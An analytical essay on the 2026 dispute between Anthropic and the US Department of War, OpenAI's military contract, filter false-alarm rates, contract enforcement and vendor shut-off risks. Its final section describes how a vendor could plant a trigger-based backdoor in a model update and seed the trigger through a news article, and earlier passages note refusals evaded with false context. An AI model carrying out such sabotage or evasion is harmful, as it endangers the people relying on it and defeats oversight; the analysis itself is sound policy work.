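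The filter is meant to score the prompts that department staff enter and refuse any that might cross a red line (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). OpenAI might also fine-tune the models so that they do not easily comply with such requests.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government would let the company build its own safety stack. Fortune (2026) reported that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. Altman also said that OpenAI would have no say in military operations. An employee might think one strike was good and another bad, he said, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript* describes OpenAI's remaining role as maintaining the safety stack and giving advice.

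It is unclear whether the filter is allowed to refuse a lawful request. The contract lets the department use the models for all lawful purposes, and some of what OpenAI wants to prevent may be lawful. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national security law, argues that OpenAI's red lines could hold only if its technical safeguards block some lawful uses. OpenAI had not published a clause that lets it block them.

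The blogger thezvi reports in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that both sides in the Anthropic negotiations apparently believed an "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal to build a safety stack that deliberately refused lawful and otherwise safe requests. Thezvi did not vouch for that interpretation. If it is right, OpenAI's filter could do little more than enforce the law as the department reads it.

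If OpenAI controls the filter, the department has accepted a risk that it said it feared from Anthropic. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could alter a model's behaviour during military operations. A vendor that updates a live filter can do this to some extent, since a badly tuned update could block legitimate requests during an operation. The department may trust OpenAI more. It may also have kept control over updates under unpublished terms, in which case OpenAI's description of a stack that it runs would overstate the company's control.

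### What has come out since

OpenAI announced the agreement before the two sides had settled how the safeguards would work. A few days later, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said that their terms "are still being negotiated". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that the parties had set aside three months to settle open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms and the situations in which the department would use the models.

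Altman wrote in early March that OpenAI's models could run only in "cloud networks" and that intelligence agencies could not use them without a contract change, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Excluding those agencies makes filtering easier. Analysts at the National Security Agency routinely work with intercepted messages, so permitted and prohibited requests there would often look alike.

On 17 March, OpenAI said it would sell its models to US defence and other government agencies through Amazon's cloud, for both classified and unclassified work. Reuters reported that this would let OpenAI support the Pentagon deal. It also makes OpenAI's claim to run its own safety stack harder to interpret, because vendors have no access to the accounts where their models run in Amazon's ordinary Bedrock service. To operate filters and read logs in a classified Amazon cloud, OpenAI would need a different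 arrangement, perhaps with its own employees with security clearances working inside Amazon's environment.

In May, OpenAI and seven other firms agreed to deploy AI on the department's classified networks. Breaking Defense (2026) lists Amazon Web Services and Microsoft among the others, so the department had at least two large cloud hosts to choose from. ChatGPT Mil followed in August, but it provides little evidence about the classified filters because the department offers it for controlled unclassified information.

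The best confirmation came in September from contract documents that The Intercept obtained. An amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations around the world. It also has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of its text. None of the documents released for Google or xAI has such a section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, so the comparison may be unfair.

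These documents support OpenAI's claim that its staff would be present, but they do not show whether those staff can read flagged prompts or whether the filter has ever blocked one. According to The Intercept, the engineers' job is to help government employees install and use the system. An engineer responsible for making a commander's project succeed may be reluctant to report it to headquarters. The expert whom Astral Codex Ten's contributors consulted was very sceptical that the department would keep OpenAI staff meaningfully involved in sensitive work.

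OpenAI also said that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. The blogger thezvi objected that Claude Gov already had classifiers that could refuse requests and engineers who could monitor queries. The California court's later findings contradicted both claims, and they rest on sworn evidence, which is stronger than thezvi's partly private sources. OpenAI's arrangement would therefore be a real advance if it works as described.

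### Does cloud-only deployment rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons under this agreement because such weapons would need a model on an edge device, which is true of some of them.

An attack drone flying where the enemy jams radio signals cannot reach a distant server, so any model that chooses its target has to be on board. The agreement keeps the models that OpenAI supplies under it off such a drone, but the department could still build one with someone else's software. In August, The New York Times reported on fully autonomous drones guided by machine learning software on Nvidia chips, according to The Intercept. OpenAI's smaller open-weight model could also run on a device in the field, and its licence would allow that, though a text model would be poorly suited to flying a drone.

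A drone with a working data link can use a model in the cloud instead of one on board. It can send pictures to the model, which compares them with a description of the target and sends back an order to strike. Astral Codex Ten points out that an AI in the cloud could steer a weapon just as a human pilot steers a drone remotely.

The delay limits what such a weapon could do. Suppose the link uses a communications satellite about 36,000 km above the Earth. A picture travels up to the satellite and down to a ground station, and the order returns the same way. The round trip is about 144,000 km, which takes roughly half a second at the speed of light. If the model needs another two seconds to answer, a truck moving at 15 metres per second travels about 37 metres before the order arrives. That is too slow for steering in the last moments before impact, but it doesn't matter for a fixed target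 such as a bridge. For a moving target, the cloud model could pick out the truck and leave a simple tracker on the drone to follow it. The weapon would then select and attack a target without human approval, even though the large model runs only in the cloud.

OpenAI's claim that a fully autonomous weapon requires edge deployment is therefore wrong for at least some designs. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought that restricting the models to the cloud made no difference, because any use of them in weapons would run there anyway. The restriction still helps somewhat, because it sends the traffic through OpenAI's filter. A long series of aerial photographs, each answered with "strike" or "wait", would look quite different from office work, but OpenAI can stop it only if the filter detects it and OpenAI is allowed to block it.

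The model can also contribute to an attack without controlling a weapon. An officer might give it intelligence reports on 200 sites and ask it to rank them as targets. The US military has already done something similar. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report that Palantir's Maven Smart System, which incorporated Claude, helped identify and prioritise targets in Iran. Planning that once took weeks happened in close to real time.

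If a person reviews the target list and orders each strike, the weapon is not autonomous. But an officer with one hour to approve 200 targets has 18 seconds for each, and if another program sends the list straight to the weapons, nobody reviews it. The model receives the same request in every case, so a filter that reads the request cannot distinguish these cases.

OpenAI could set the filter to refuse every request to rank targets. The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT already declines to help prioritise drone strikes. The department would be very unlikely to accept this restriction on a model meant to support military planning, and OpenAI's red line covers only directing autonomous weapons.

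Vendors may not find out afterwards how their models were used either. On the first day of the Iran war, an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in that strike, he said he did not know.

### "20% real and 80% safety theater"

Amodei attacked OpenAI's approach in a memo to Anthropic's employees, which leaked the following week. According to The Decoder, he judged such safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He argued that a model lacks information about whether a human is in the loop, whether the data it is analysing comes from Americans or foreigners, and whether a customer gave the data with consent or someone bought it "in sketchier ways". He also wrote that refusals are unreliable and that a user can sometimes get around one just by giving the model false information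 about the data.

He was equally critical of Palantir, which had offered both companies a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses. He said Palantir assumed that Anthropic's real problem was unhappy employees, and that Anthropic needed something to placate them or hide what was happening. This criticism does not apply directly to OpenAI's filter, because OpenAI reportedly does not work with Palantir on defence.

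Amodei's percentages are a rival's guess, and he did not explain what they were percentages of. He wrote on the day OpenAI took over business that Anthropic was losing. But Anthropic had more experience with classified deployment than any other AI vendor, and readers can judge his reasons separately from his estimate.

OpenAI had made most of its case publicly before the memo leaked. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, argued that usage policies alone "are not a guarantee of anything". She said Anthropic had to rely on them because it had reduced or removed safeguards in its classified deployments. OpenAI would combine its contract with a safety stack, limits on where the models run, and AI experts involved in important uses. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said people at Anthropic seemed to have "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", since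 a vendor always depends to some extent on how the department interprets the terms.

This is a good argument for having more than one safeguard, but safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. The model and the filter read the same text, so if a user falsely describes a set of American phone records as foreign, the error may get past both. An engineer who has worked on the project for a month is much harder to fool. The human reviewers are therefore OpenAI's best answer to Amodei's objection, but the government has blacked out the part of the arrangement that describes their powers.

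Mulligan conceded that OpenAI "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", though the contract forbids using its models for mass domestic surveillance. On 2 March, OpenAI announced an addition to the contract that covers deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased personal data. This makes the rule clearer but doesn't help a filter detect who bought the data.

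### The same request with different data

An analyst might upload a table with columns for device number, site number and time, and write, "Find every device that visited site 14 more than three times in March, and list the other sites it visited."

In one office, the devices are work phones that the department issued to its own staff at a base in Texas, and the staff have agreed to be tracked. The security office is conducting an ordinary internal investigation to find out who was at Site 14, a laboratory from which documents have gone missing.

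In another office, the table comes from a data broker and covers the private phones of people living nearby, and Site 14 is a mosque. OpenAI's added wording forbids this use because it deliberately tracks Americans with commercially acquired data.

The two analysts type the same words and each get back a list of numbers, but one is doing a security investigation and the other is doing surveillance. A filter has to block both requests or allow both. Training it on more examples of the request would not help, because the text does not show the analyst's purpose.

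Real files often contain clues that this table lacks, such as map coordinates, names or a broker's column headings. A filter could catch an analyst who leaves them in, but an analyst who knows the use is prohibited could delete them in a minute. Analysts could often leave them in, since they may not know about the ban. Kahn describes the purchase of such data by military intelligence as a legal grey area, and Astral Codex Ten says the government may analyse most data it buys from companies however it likes.

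The filter needs information from outside the prompt to separate the two cases reliably. The department could label each dataset with who collected it, how, and under what legal authority, and the filter could check the label before allowing the request. This would help against an employee who misuses data without a supervisor's knowledge, but it would help much less if the department's leaders had approved the project, because the department also writes the labels.

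### Why most flags are false alarms

Even a filter that can recognise misuse produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Kelley reported almost 1.7 million users of GenAI.mil by July. The other figures in this example are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. If each user sent ten prompts a day, the daily total would be about 17 million, which is probably too high because many of them may have tried the portal only once. Suppose also that one prompt in a million is prohibited, and that the filter catches 90% of prohibited prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones.

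| | Prompts a day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 17 | About 15 |
| Legitimate | 16,999,983 | About 17,000 |

Although the filter is correct about 99.9% of the time, only about one flag in 1,100 identifies actual misuse. A smaller classified system would produce fewer flags, but the proportion that identify misuse would be the same if misuse were equally rare.

If a reviewer needs three minutes for each flag, the day's flags take about 850 hours to read, which is full-time work for more than 100 people with clearances. Each would read about 160 flags a day and find a real case only about once every seven working days, so it would be hard to stay alert.

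False alarms are a much smaller problem for automatic blocking than for human review. In this example, each user would be wrongly blocked about once every 100 days. That would be a minor nuisance to someone filling in a travel form but could be unacceptable in missile defence.

Anthropic has published error rates for its commercial filters, which mainly block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. In early 2025, its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that filters cut the success rate of a set of test attacks from 86% to 4.4% and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The next table applies those rates to the example, still assuming that the filter catches 90% of misuse.

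| False alarm rate | False flags a day | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (Anthropic, 2025) | About 64,600 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 0.1% (assumed) | About 17,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.05% (Anthropic, 2026) | About 8,500 | 1 in 560 |

This is a large improvement in a year, but at the 2026 rate reviewers would still discard more than 500 flags for every real one. For half the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million. A military filter may also do worse than Anthropic's, because instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, while a table of phone locations may be harmless or prohibited depending on where it came from. OpenAI gave no error rates for its military filter when it announced the agreement.

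A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Anthropic's newer system runs a test that uses little compute on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. Suppose the second check in the example keeps 90% of the real flags and only 1% of the false ones. Reviewers would then see about 14 real flags and 170 false ones, which two people could read in a day. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the two checks will often misclassify the same prompts.

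Under their 2025 contracts with the department, OpenAI and the other vendors can receive test data based on military tasks, along with briefings on missions, according to The Intercept. If the department allowed it, a vendor could also use this material to train its filter to better recognize legitimate military work.

Mass surveillance can be easier to catch than a single dangerous question because it involves so many requests. If an office runs a million phone transcripts through the model in a day and the filter flags just 1% of them, that one account produces 10,000 flags. A reviewer who reads flags one at a time could miss the pattern, but a program that groups them by account would find it immediately. This is probably the best case for OpenAI's approach, because a filter can miss almost every request and still expose the project.

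It works only if the filter flags the transcripts at least slightly more often than ordinary work. If it flags them at the usual rate of 0.1%, they produce 1,000 flags, but the account stands out only for its volume, and someone at OpenAI would have to ask the department what the transcripts were.

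## Contract terms and how a breach would be found

If the department declined to tell OpenAI what a million phone transcripts were for, OpenAI would have to rely on its contract. Legally, a usage restriction is only a promise, and if the customer breaks it, the vendor can end the contract or sue. OpenAI says its remedy for a breach by the department is to end the contract, and that it doesn't expect a breach.

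### Who made the promise

The organisation that agreed to the vendor's terms may not be the one using the model. The companies that run the department's platforms accepted Anthropic's usage policy for defence work. Michael's memorandum supporting the supply chain risk designation refers to Anthropic's terms in "their existing contract with our Prime contractor". An analyst using the model at a military headquarters may never have dealt with Anthropic.

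If that analyst broke the ban on mass surveillance, Anthropic's clearest claim would be against the contractor, and only if the contractor had agreed to take responsibility for its users' conduct. Anthropic also had a direct agreement with the department, signed in July 2025 and worth up to $200 million over two years, but the model reached classified networks through Palantir. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University Law School who specialises in government purchasing, points out that such an arrangement can spread the restrictions over several contracts. The vendor's own agreement with the government may therefore not settle how the military uses the model.

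### From a breach to a remedy

Suppose an office on a classified network buys the location records of three million Americans and uses a model to profile each person, which the vendor's terms forbid.

A vendor has to learn of a breach before it can enforce its terms. When its model runs on a classified network, the vendor cannot see the prompts, and the people who know about the project hold clearances and could commit a crime by describing it to the vendor's lawyers. Even a vendor employee with a clearance could not simply report the breach to headquarters, where most colleagues lack one. The contractor may know, but it depends on the agency for business. The remaining channel is the press, which is how Microsoft learned about Unit 8200, but leaking from a classified network is riskier for the source than it was in that case.

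In February 2026, people close to the Anthropic talks disagreed about how much the company could see of its customers' use. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* quotes one source who doubted that Anthropic had enough visibility to be comfortable with every use, and another who said that it did and that the company was confident customers followed its policies. The California court later found that Anthropic had no direct view of the department's use, so any such confidence presumably rested on what its partners told it.

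Next, the vendor needs proof, but the logs are on the agency's network and the agency decides who may read them. The two sides may also disagree about what the contract's words mean. According to a guest post on Astral Codex Ten, the government uses "mass domestic surveillance" only for searching its databases in bulk, and calls building those databases "gathering". A director of national intelligence once answered "no" under oath when asked whether the National Security Agency collects any data on millions of Americans, though the post's contributors say it does, by the ordinary meaning of the question. An office that looked up its three million people one at a time could argue that it had conducted three million targeted searches.

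The vendor also needs standing, a legal stake that entitles it to sue. A vendor that signed with the agency has standing, but one that signed only with a contractor generally can't sue the agency for breaking a promise the contractor made. The people in the location records signed no contract, so they could try a constitutional claim instead. But they would have to show that the office had their data, and courts have broadly refused standing to people who wanted to test the president's claimed power to order intelligence surveillance.

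The type of contract determines where a vendor can take a claim. Tillipman explains that the Contract Disputes Act applies to ordinary federal contracts. The vendor typically has to keep working during the dispute, which can last months or years, and the usual remedy is money. Anthropic's direct deal was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible form outside the government's main purchasing rules, and press reports suggest that other AI deals have the same form. The Act does not cover these agreements, so the vendor has only the procedures it negotiated. Money is also a poor remedy here, because most of the harm fell on the people in the records. The office paid for the model and the vendor lost no sales, so the vendor's own loss would be hard to calculate.

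Even then, the state secrets privilege can end the case. It lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), two companies that had been building a stealth aircraft for the Navy argued that the government had withheld information they needed. The Supreme Court held that when secrets prevent a court from deciding such a dispute, the court should leave both sides where they stood before the lawsuit. A vendor in that position would get nothing, and the office would keep its profiles.

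The vendor could terminate the contract without going to court, but termination comes after the breach and withdraws the model from every user, including those who followed the rules. It also may not stop the government from using the model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. The government can also end most contracts whenever it likes, so a vendor that complains about one use risks losing the whole account.

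A vendor that operates the servers avoids much of this because it can suspend an account when it suspects a breach and let the customer decide whether to sue.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

The Trump administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the July 2025 agreement, as an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) notes. Hegseth reversed that position on 9 January 2026 in his AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026). He ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

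No contract term can let the department use a model in a way that a statute forbids. But under this term, the vendor loses its say over uses that the law allows or does not clearly address, and the department's lawyers make the first decision about which uses those are. Tillipman reads the memorandum as also covering technical safeguards, because a model that refuses a lawful military request limits lawful applications too.

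### The negotiations

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the private talks as consistently respectful. Amodei argued largely on technical grounds. He wrote that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that using it for domestic surveillance could collect more information about Americans than the user intended. In an email on 15 January, he said that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the department's expertise.

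Anthropic also objected on principle, telling the court that dropping the two limits would "contradict our deeply held values". This suggests that a more reliable Claude would not have resolved the dispute. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

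The two sides' accounts differ most over exceptions. In his memorandum, Michael accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a later declaration, he based this on the 4 December meeting, where he said Anthropic told officials to call in real time for exceptions. The court understood this as an offer to allow exceptions to the usage policy. It found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond the policy, and Amodei has said the company never tried to limit use "in an ad hoc manner".

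Both descriptions could fit the same conversation. Anthropic may have considered a phone call more flexible than an absolute ban, while needing the vendor's permission would feel like a veto to an officer with minutes to respond to an attack. But Anthropic could neither block the use nor see it, so it would have had to rely on the department to honour the requirement.

On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were "understandable". He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses or have the company designated a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he threatened to obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. Amodei called the threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it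 was essential.

Talks continued after the deadline passed. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI negotiated its agreement in a few days, and Altman later admitted it was rushed. The part OpenAI has published starts by allowing the department to use the company's models "for all lawful purposes". The limits that follow mostly refer to existing law and policy.

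Under the contract, the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy is the department's Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". According to Astral Codex Ten, the government calls this a flexible term whose meaning can vary between weapons and situations. If the department decides that a weapon needs no human control, the clause does not forbid the system from directing it independently.

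The original surveillance clause bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which implies that constrained monitoring is allowed. After a public backlash, including a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, the parties added two sentences on 2 March. The first says that, "consistent with applicable laws", nobody shall intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second extends this to deliberate tracking with purchased personal data. This extension is a real improvement in the written terms, because buying such data without a warrant was Amodei's main example of surveillance that the law still allows.

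Tillipman sees two weaknesses in the addition. The opening phrase may only reinforce the ban, or it may limit the ban to what the law already prohibits, and the department interprets that law. The word "intentionally" also leaves room for surveillance as a by-product. For example, an analyst might ask the model to map a foreign smuggling ring from intercepted messages and receive profiles of 300 Americans who wrote to its members. The department could say that it did not intend to monitor them. Tillipman suggests defining "domestic surveillance" to include foreseeable results like these.

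OpenAI says that its contract fixes the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, but in a sentence about testing weapons, not the one about human control. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the laws' names and do not specify a version. The opening permission refers only to "applicable law". The expert whom Astral Codex Ten's contributors consulted doubted that the limits would stay the same if the law changed, though an unpublished clause could settle the question.

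### Google, xAI and the May agreements

Google's agreement for classified work, signed in April, permits "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Reuters relayed the wording from a report by The Information, a technology news site. Under the clause, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". In a contract, "should not" usually expresses a wish, while "shall not" creates a duty. It is also unclear whether the oversight condition applies to surveillance. If it does, the clause does not cover mass surveillance that a person supervises.

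Under the agreement, Google also has no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its own settings and filters. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised his employer's deal as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google says it remains committed to the view that nobody should use AI for those two purposes without appropriate human oversight.

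Less is public about xAI. A source told Axios in February that it had accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level.

| Terms | General rule | Surveillance | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's defence policy, January 2026 | Anything the policy does not prohibit | No mass surveillance of Americans | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI, February and March 2026 | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
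| Google, April 2026, as reported | Any lawful government purpose | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance | "Should not be used for" weapons without human oversight |
| xAI, as reported | All lawful use | No limit reported | No limit reported |

The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the eight May agreements are for "lawful operational use". Two of the eight companies, Amazon and Microsoft, also host other vendors' models. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's, and that Anthropic was the only AI lab to refuse. If a cloud company has promised the department any lawful use of what it hosts, enforcing a vendor's narrower policy on the same servers will be awkward.

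### Who should decide?

The department's case is based on democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law or withhold money, and courts can stop illegal conduct, but vendors are unelected. If each vendor set its own rules, a department with eight suppliers could have eight definitions of surveillance, and an officer would need to know which company's model was inside an application before using it. Officials told Axios that arguing with Anthropic over individual uses, before or after the fact, would be unworkable. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object if another vendor's owner barred the military from using a model to help an ally the owner disliked.

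Amodei accepts that the department makes military decisions, and claims only the right to decline two kinds of work. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) observes that technology suppliers very often restrict how their products are used, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. The department did so. Its argument about democracy is a good reason to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from OpenAI, but it does not oblige Anthropic to sell.

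Anthropic's best argument is that the law was written when surveillance took more work. Amodei points out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture of every person's life. In the past, the main protection was that no agency could employ enough people to read every message in a large database. Astral Codex Ten warns that an AI could read them all and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. It makes a similar argument about weapons. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on protesters, and replacing them with machines that always obey would remove that check.

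The department can fairly reply that, in principle, Congress should change the law, but Axios reported in April that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI. Until it does, the executive's own lawyers decide in practice what "lawful" means, at least at first. After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration's lawyers concluded that the president could authorise the bulk collection of Americans' phone and internet records without warrants. The programme later moved under court supervision, and Congress eventually ended it. In the early years, a contract allowing all lawful uses would have given a vendor no grounds to object.

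Anthropic therefore has the better argument on surveillance, where the gap in the law is specific and large. The two sides' arguments are closer in strength on weapons. Everyone in the dispute expects armies to use some autonomous weapons, and Amodei writes that they may prove critical to national defence. He objects that today's models are too unreliable, but the department is at least equipped to test their reliability.

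Scholars studying the dispute tend to think that a contract is the wrong place to settle either question. The Oxford comment argues that contractual mechanisms "are not a substitute for governance frameworks" that can keep up with AI-enabled warfare. Tillipman calls the present system "regulation by contract". A contract binds only its parties, who negotiate it and can change it in private. She notes that no formal legal review prompted OpenAI's 2 March changes, and that Altman announced them in a social media post. She wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions instead. Her criticism applies to the department's standard term as much as to Anthropic's bans, because "any lawful use" is also a policy on military AI that officials adopted through purchasing.

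### The clause for civilian agencies

In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed the same approach for its own contracts. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing to answer because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but did not require the vendor to retrain the model. A vendor that used a filter to block requests under its usage policy would have breached the contract.

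GSA had dropped both terms by June, after heavy criticism from industry. The revised draft limited the licence to the purposes in the contract or order and to the product's commercially available features, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

GSA issued a final version in the autumn as a class deviation, which departs from its usual regulations and serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or makes a formal rule. It took effect on 19 October, and contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA has promised a formal rulemaking with public comment but has set no date. The changes Will describes include neither of the deleted terms.

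The final clause still weakens a vendor's usage policy. It overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. If an agency's order calls for work that the vendor's policy forbids, the agency could argue that the order prevails. The contractor must report its own material violations to the government within 72 hours, but the March draft did not require agencies to tell a vendor when agency staff misused a model.

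The data rules could make misuse harder to find even on servers the vendor operates. The March draft required "eyes off" handling, which allowed people to read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The June draft kept limits on human access. The final clause lets hosting, support and security companies see the data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A vendor that wanted to read an agency's prompts to check for surveillance would have to argue that enforcing its usage policy was part of performing the contract.

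## Updates, shut-off and replacement

A vendor decides what it will supply next, even if it cannot read an agency's prompts and would struggle to enforce its contract in court. With a remote API, it can also stop the service within minutes or replace the model overnight without changing the interface. Once the agency has its own copy, the vendor can only withhold new versions, change the next one or end support, and the agency may not be affected for months.

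### What the vendor keeps after delivery

An agency loses nothing on the day a vendor withholds its next model, but the agency's disadvantage grows as better models reach other users, including its opponents.

Events in the spring of 2026 suggest how much a government may want the newest model. On 7 April, five weeks after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Mythos around the same time. The government gave the court no evidence to explain why it would want such projects with a company it considered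 an intolerable risk.

However, Mythos did not get Anthropic the contract terms it wanted. The department kept moving classified work to other vendors, whose models it evidently considered good enough. Withholding a model puts pressure on a customer only if the customer wants that particular model.

A vendor can also train new restrictions into its next version. API customers get those restrictions once the vendor retires the old version. An agency with its own copy can test the new version and keep the old one, so the vendor can impose new restrictions on that agency only by combining them with an improvement the agency badly wants.

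Ending support has the mildest effect. An agency whose model wrongly refused some requests might be unable to get a corrected version, but it could still use its copy for everything else.

The government tried to stop Anthropic from doing even this. On 27 February, Trump told agencies to stop using the company's products but gave those like the Defense Department six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was not helpful during the phase-out. Hegseth announced that the company would keep serving the department for up to six months. In March, Anthropic told a court that this demand contradicted the ban on other contractors using Claude, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

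In a government cloud, whoever administers the servers can switch off a running model, so a vendor that wanted to cut off an agency would have to persuade the host to do it. An agency worried about interruptions should therefore consider its cloud company and contractors as well as the vendor.

### From a kill switch to a "poisoned" update

Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March contained the government's entire rationale for the designation. He warned that Anthropic could "disable its technology" or change the model's behaviour during an operation if it felt the department had crossed its red lines. He also described a risk of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He went further in a court declaration on 17 March, calling it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the department's use of Claude before or during an operation.

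Anthropic would need a connection to the running model to update, shut off or replace it, and the government did not dispute the company's sworn evidence that it had none. The drift theory also fails, because a deployed copy of Claude takes in no new training data.

Michael filed another declaration on 24 March. It had a section on Anthropic's access to the model, but no longer mentioned a shut-off and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers later described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliver a new version it had secretly tampered with. They wrote that whether Anthropic had real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

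Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, treated this change as one sign that the official reasons were a pretext. She reasoned that if the department had really believed Anthropic could shut Claude off during a battle, that danger would presumably have been central to its case. She also pointed to the speed of the process. Michael wrote his risk assessment one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, while still negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The department's own regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence.

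An official outside the negotiations might have asked how the department had installed Claude before writing that Anthropic could disable it. Lin found that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if the department had raised the concern with it first.

The government is less believable because it changed its argument, but the new argument could still be right. A poisoned update is a different risk that could exist even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery.

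### Would testing catch it?

The department can protect itself against a bad update in ways it could not against a remote shut-off. Each new Claude model arrives as a complete replacement and goes through testing first, so the department can reject it, delay it, or keep the old copy ready in case the new one has problems.

Lin concluded that worries about future models were not urgent because the department controlled when to install them. In a second declaration, Michael mentioned an audit of the Anthropic technology already in use, but the government did not claim the audit had found anything malicious.

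Testing is still weak against a model that someone has trained to fail only on a particular trigger. Suppose the model gives wrong coordinates whenever a certain two-word operation name appears. If each word could be any of 10,000, there are 100 million possible names, and a tester who tried one a second would need more than three years to try them all. With 100 copies running at once, the search would take about 12 days, but the tester would first have to guess that the trigger was an operation name.

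Sabotaging the model would also be difficult. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts and would not know the names of future operations, so it would have to guess at a trigger before delivery. To make Claude fail whenever someone put it to a forbidden use, Anthropic would have to train it to recognise that use from the text alone, which is often impossible.

A more practical method would be to pick an odd phrase as the trigger and later publish it somewhere analysts often copy from, such as a news article. Analysts would then carry the trigger onto the classified network themselves. But the model would fail for everyone who pasted in that article, and investigators would have a good chance of noticing the pattern.

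A vendor could therefore poison an update, but that would be a clumsy way to interfere with a particular operation. A vendor that runs the model on its own servers doesn't need to plant a trigger, because it can watch events and act when it chooses. Every vendor's model carries this risk, so the government had to argue that Anthropic was unusually likely to poison an update.

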